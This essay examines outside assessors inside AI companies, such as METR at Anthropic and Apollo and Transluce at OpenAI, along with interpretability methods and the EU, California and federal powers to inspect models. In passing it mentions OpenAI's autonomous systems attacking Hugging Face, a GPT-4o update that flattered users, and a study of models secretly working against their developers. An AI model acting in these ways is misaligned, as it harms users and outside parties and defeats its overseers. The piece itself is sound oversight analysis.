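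Documents also let an assessor judge an argument before the public relies on it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic report on AI doing AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But an assessor who reads only what the company hands over cannot know what is missing. Interviews help because an employee may mention a test that is not in the documents.

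An assessor can have good access and still be unable to speak freely. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw chain of thought, the notes a model writes before it answers. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to an outside team and compared the idea to supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman's promise came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

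Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help people misuse AI. It also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal:

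| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, training data and test results, and some employees | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
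| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

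Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legal advice and model design, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian account (2026). METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers will see what those managers removed from the public version. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors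 should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable when a finding could help an attacker, but less so when it concerns a chatbot flattering its users.

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's terms is about assessors' access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The requirement to involve OpenAI matters because testers with doubts, like those who sensed something was off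 about GPT-4o, may not want to raise them through their employer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it than from a report written for them.

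### What METR could tell the public

The fullest result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

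METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since competitors would be interested in how a company doubled its pace. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR, instead of Anthropic, about what the evidence showed.

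Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. Under the October agreement, its redaction rights are supposed to be narrower, so later reports should contain more of the evidence if it keeps to the agreement.

METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

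### What researchers can read inside a model

Assessors with access to a model's internals can now learn more from them than they could a few years ago. In 2016 Jenna Burrell found that the inner units, or neurons, of a small network for reading digits didn't match anything a person would name. In larger networks, researchers found single neurons that responded to unrelated things. One neuron might respond to both legal language and recipes, for example. The usual explanation was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some neurons have to help represent several concepts.

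Researchers trained a second program on the first program's activations to separate the mixtures. Both Rudin and the defenders of black boxes distrust explanations made this way.

Two recent results suggest that researchers may often be able to do without the second program. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most individual neurons are understandable. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. For example, a neuron might signal legal language when its activation is positive and recipes when it is negative. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) also found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

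This could have helped with GPT-4o. OpenAI's researchers could have run the same thousand conversations through the old and new versions and compared the activations. If neurons associated with praise had become much more active, the researchers would have had a measurement to support the testers' feeling that something was off. Someone would still have had to read the conversations to judge whether the praise was excessive.

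A regulator needs more than a list of neurons and their functions. Unlike a word in the spam filter, a neuron in a language model has no fixed effect on the result, because its effect depends on thousands of other neurons. Knowing what each one responds to does not reveal what they will do together in a new conversation. Many neurons also remain unexplained. If a model had a million neurons and 10% had no clear function, 100,000 would be unexplained, and one of them could matter. Cammarata's estimate is for one open model, and companies keep the weights of many of the most widely used chatbots secret.

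To block a release or fine a company, an official would have to show that the model harms people or that the company broke a rule. The law does not define a violation in terms of neurons. Finding a neuron that responds to flattery can help her decide where to look, but she would then need test conversations, logs or documents to show the harm or violation.

### What the law lets officials demand

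The European Union has the strongest powers. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can require the company to provide access through an interface or even source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's sale and impose fines up to the same limit as those under Article 50. A company can be fined for refusing the Commission access, whereas OpenAI risks only bad publicity if it turns down Transluce's requests.

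The Commission can evaluate a model when documents do not settle whether the company complies, or to investigate "systemic" risks from the most capable models. Flattery might count as such a risk if it were serious enough, because the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation as one. It is less clear that an update like the one in April 2025, which lasted a few days, would qualify.

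California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of those risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

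SB 53 requires companies to disclose whether outsiders tested a model but does not require them to allow outside testing. It also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gives a million people slightly worse marriage advice would not meet that definition. By contrast, California's rules for driverless taxis let officials act when cars enter closed lanes, even if no one is hurt.

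A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies may reasonably doubt how voluntary the framework is. The public cannot judge how voluntary it is, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

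Federal officials therefore have considerable practical power over a model's release but no published standard for using that power. If they approve a model, outsiders cannot tell what they tested.

### The case for voluntary assessment, and the reply

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments confirm a company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. The GPT-4o update supports the point about blind spots, since OpenAI had three kinds of evidence and still misjudged the model.

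Voluntary agreements are also faster than regulation. Anthropic announced METR's access about a month after promising it, while the EU's rules on hiring software are still on hold. Few people know how to assess these models, and many of them work at organisations such as METR and Apollo, not in government. New York's enforcement of its hiring law shows the risk of having an agency without that expertise check software. Companies may also let a nonprofit read material they would fight to keep from a regulator. Early agreements can show lawmakers which kinds of access matter. Interviews and internal messages, for example, now look much more important than they would to someone who saw an assessment as a set of test questions.

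In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties to a client would normally have to step aside. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but the criteria do not cover friendships. METR took no payment for its eleven-week assessment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

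METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that the ties did not silence it. Its lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. METR can conclude that a threshold may have been crossed, but only Anthropic decides what to do about it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Even if no company does so, an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be polite. Transluce, for instance, expects to negotiate broader access to OpenAI in early 2027. Its promise to publish what OpenAI refuses is a useful protection because it lets readers see how OpenAI treated Transluce.

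Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If the company redacts most of the evidence one team saw, no other team can check that team's findings. A law could require companies to keep the records and show them to another assessor on request, without making them public.

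Companies can also decline voluntary assessment, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. A law could keep the specialists and the deep access but let a public body choose the assessor, set the minimum access and decide disputes over redactions. The European Commission can already do something similar by appointing independent experts for a particular investigation, though this does not put a permanent team inside each company.

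The present agreements also leave out much of what ordinary users would want checked. METR's work at Anthropic was about how fast AI is improving AI, and Apollo will study whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce's work comes closest to addressing the problem of April 2025, because it will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect manipulation. None of the agreements appears to require anyone outside OpenAI to try the next routine ChatGPT update before hundreds of millions of people get it.
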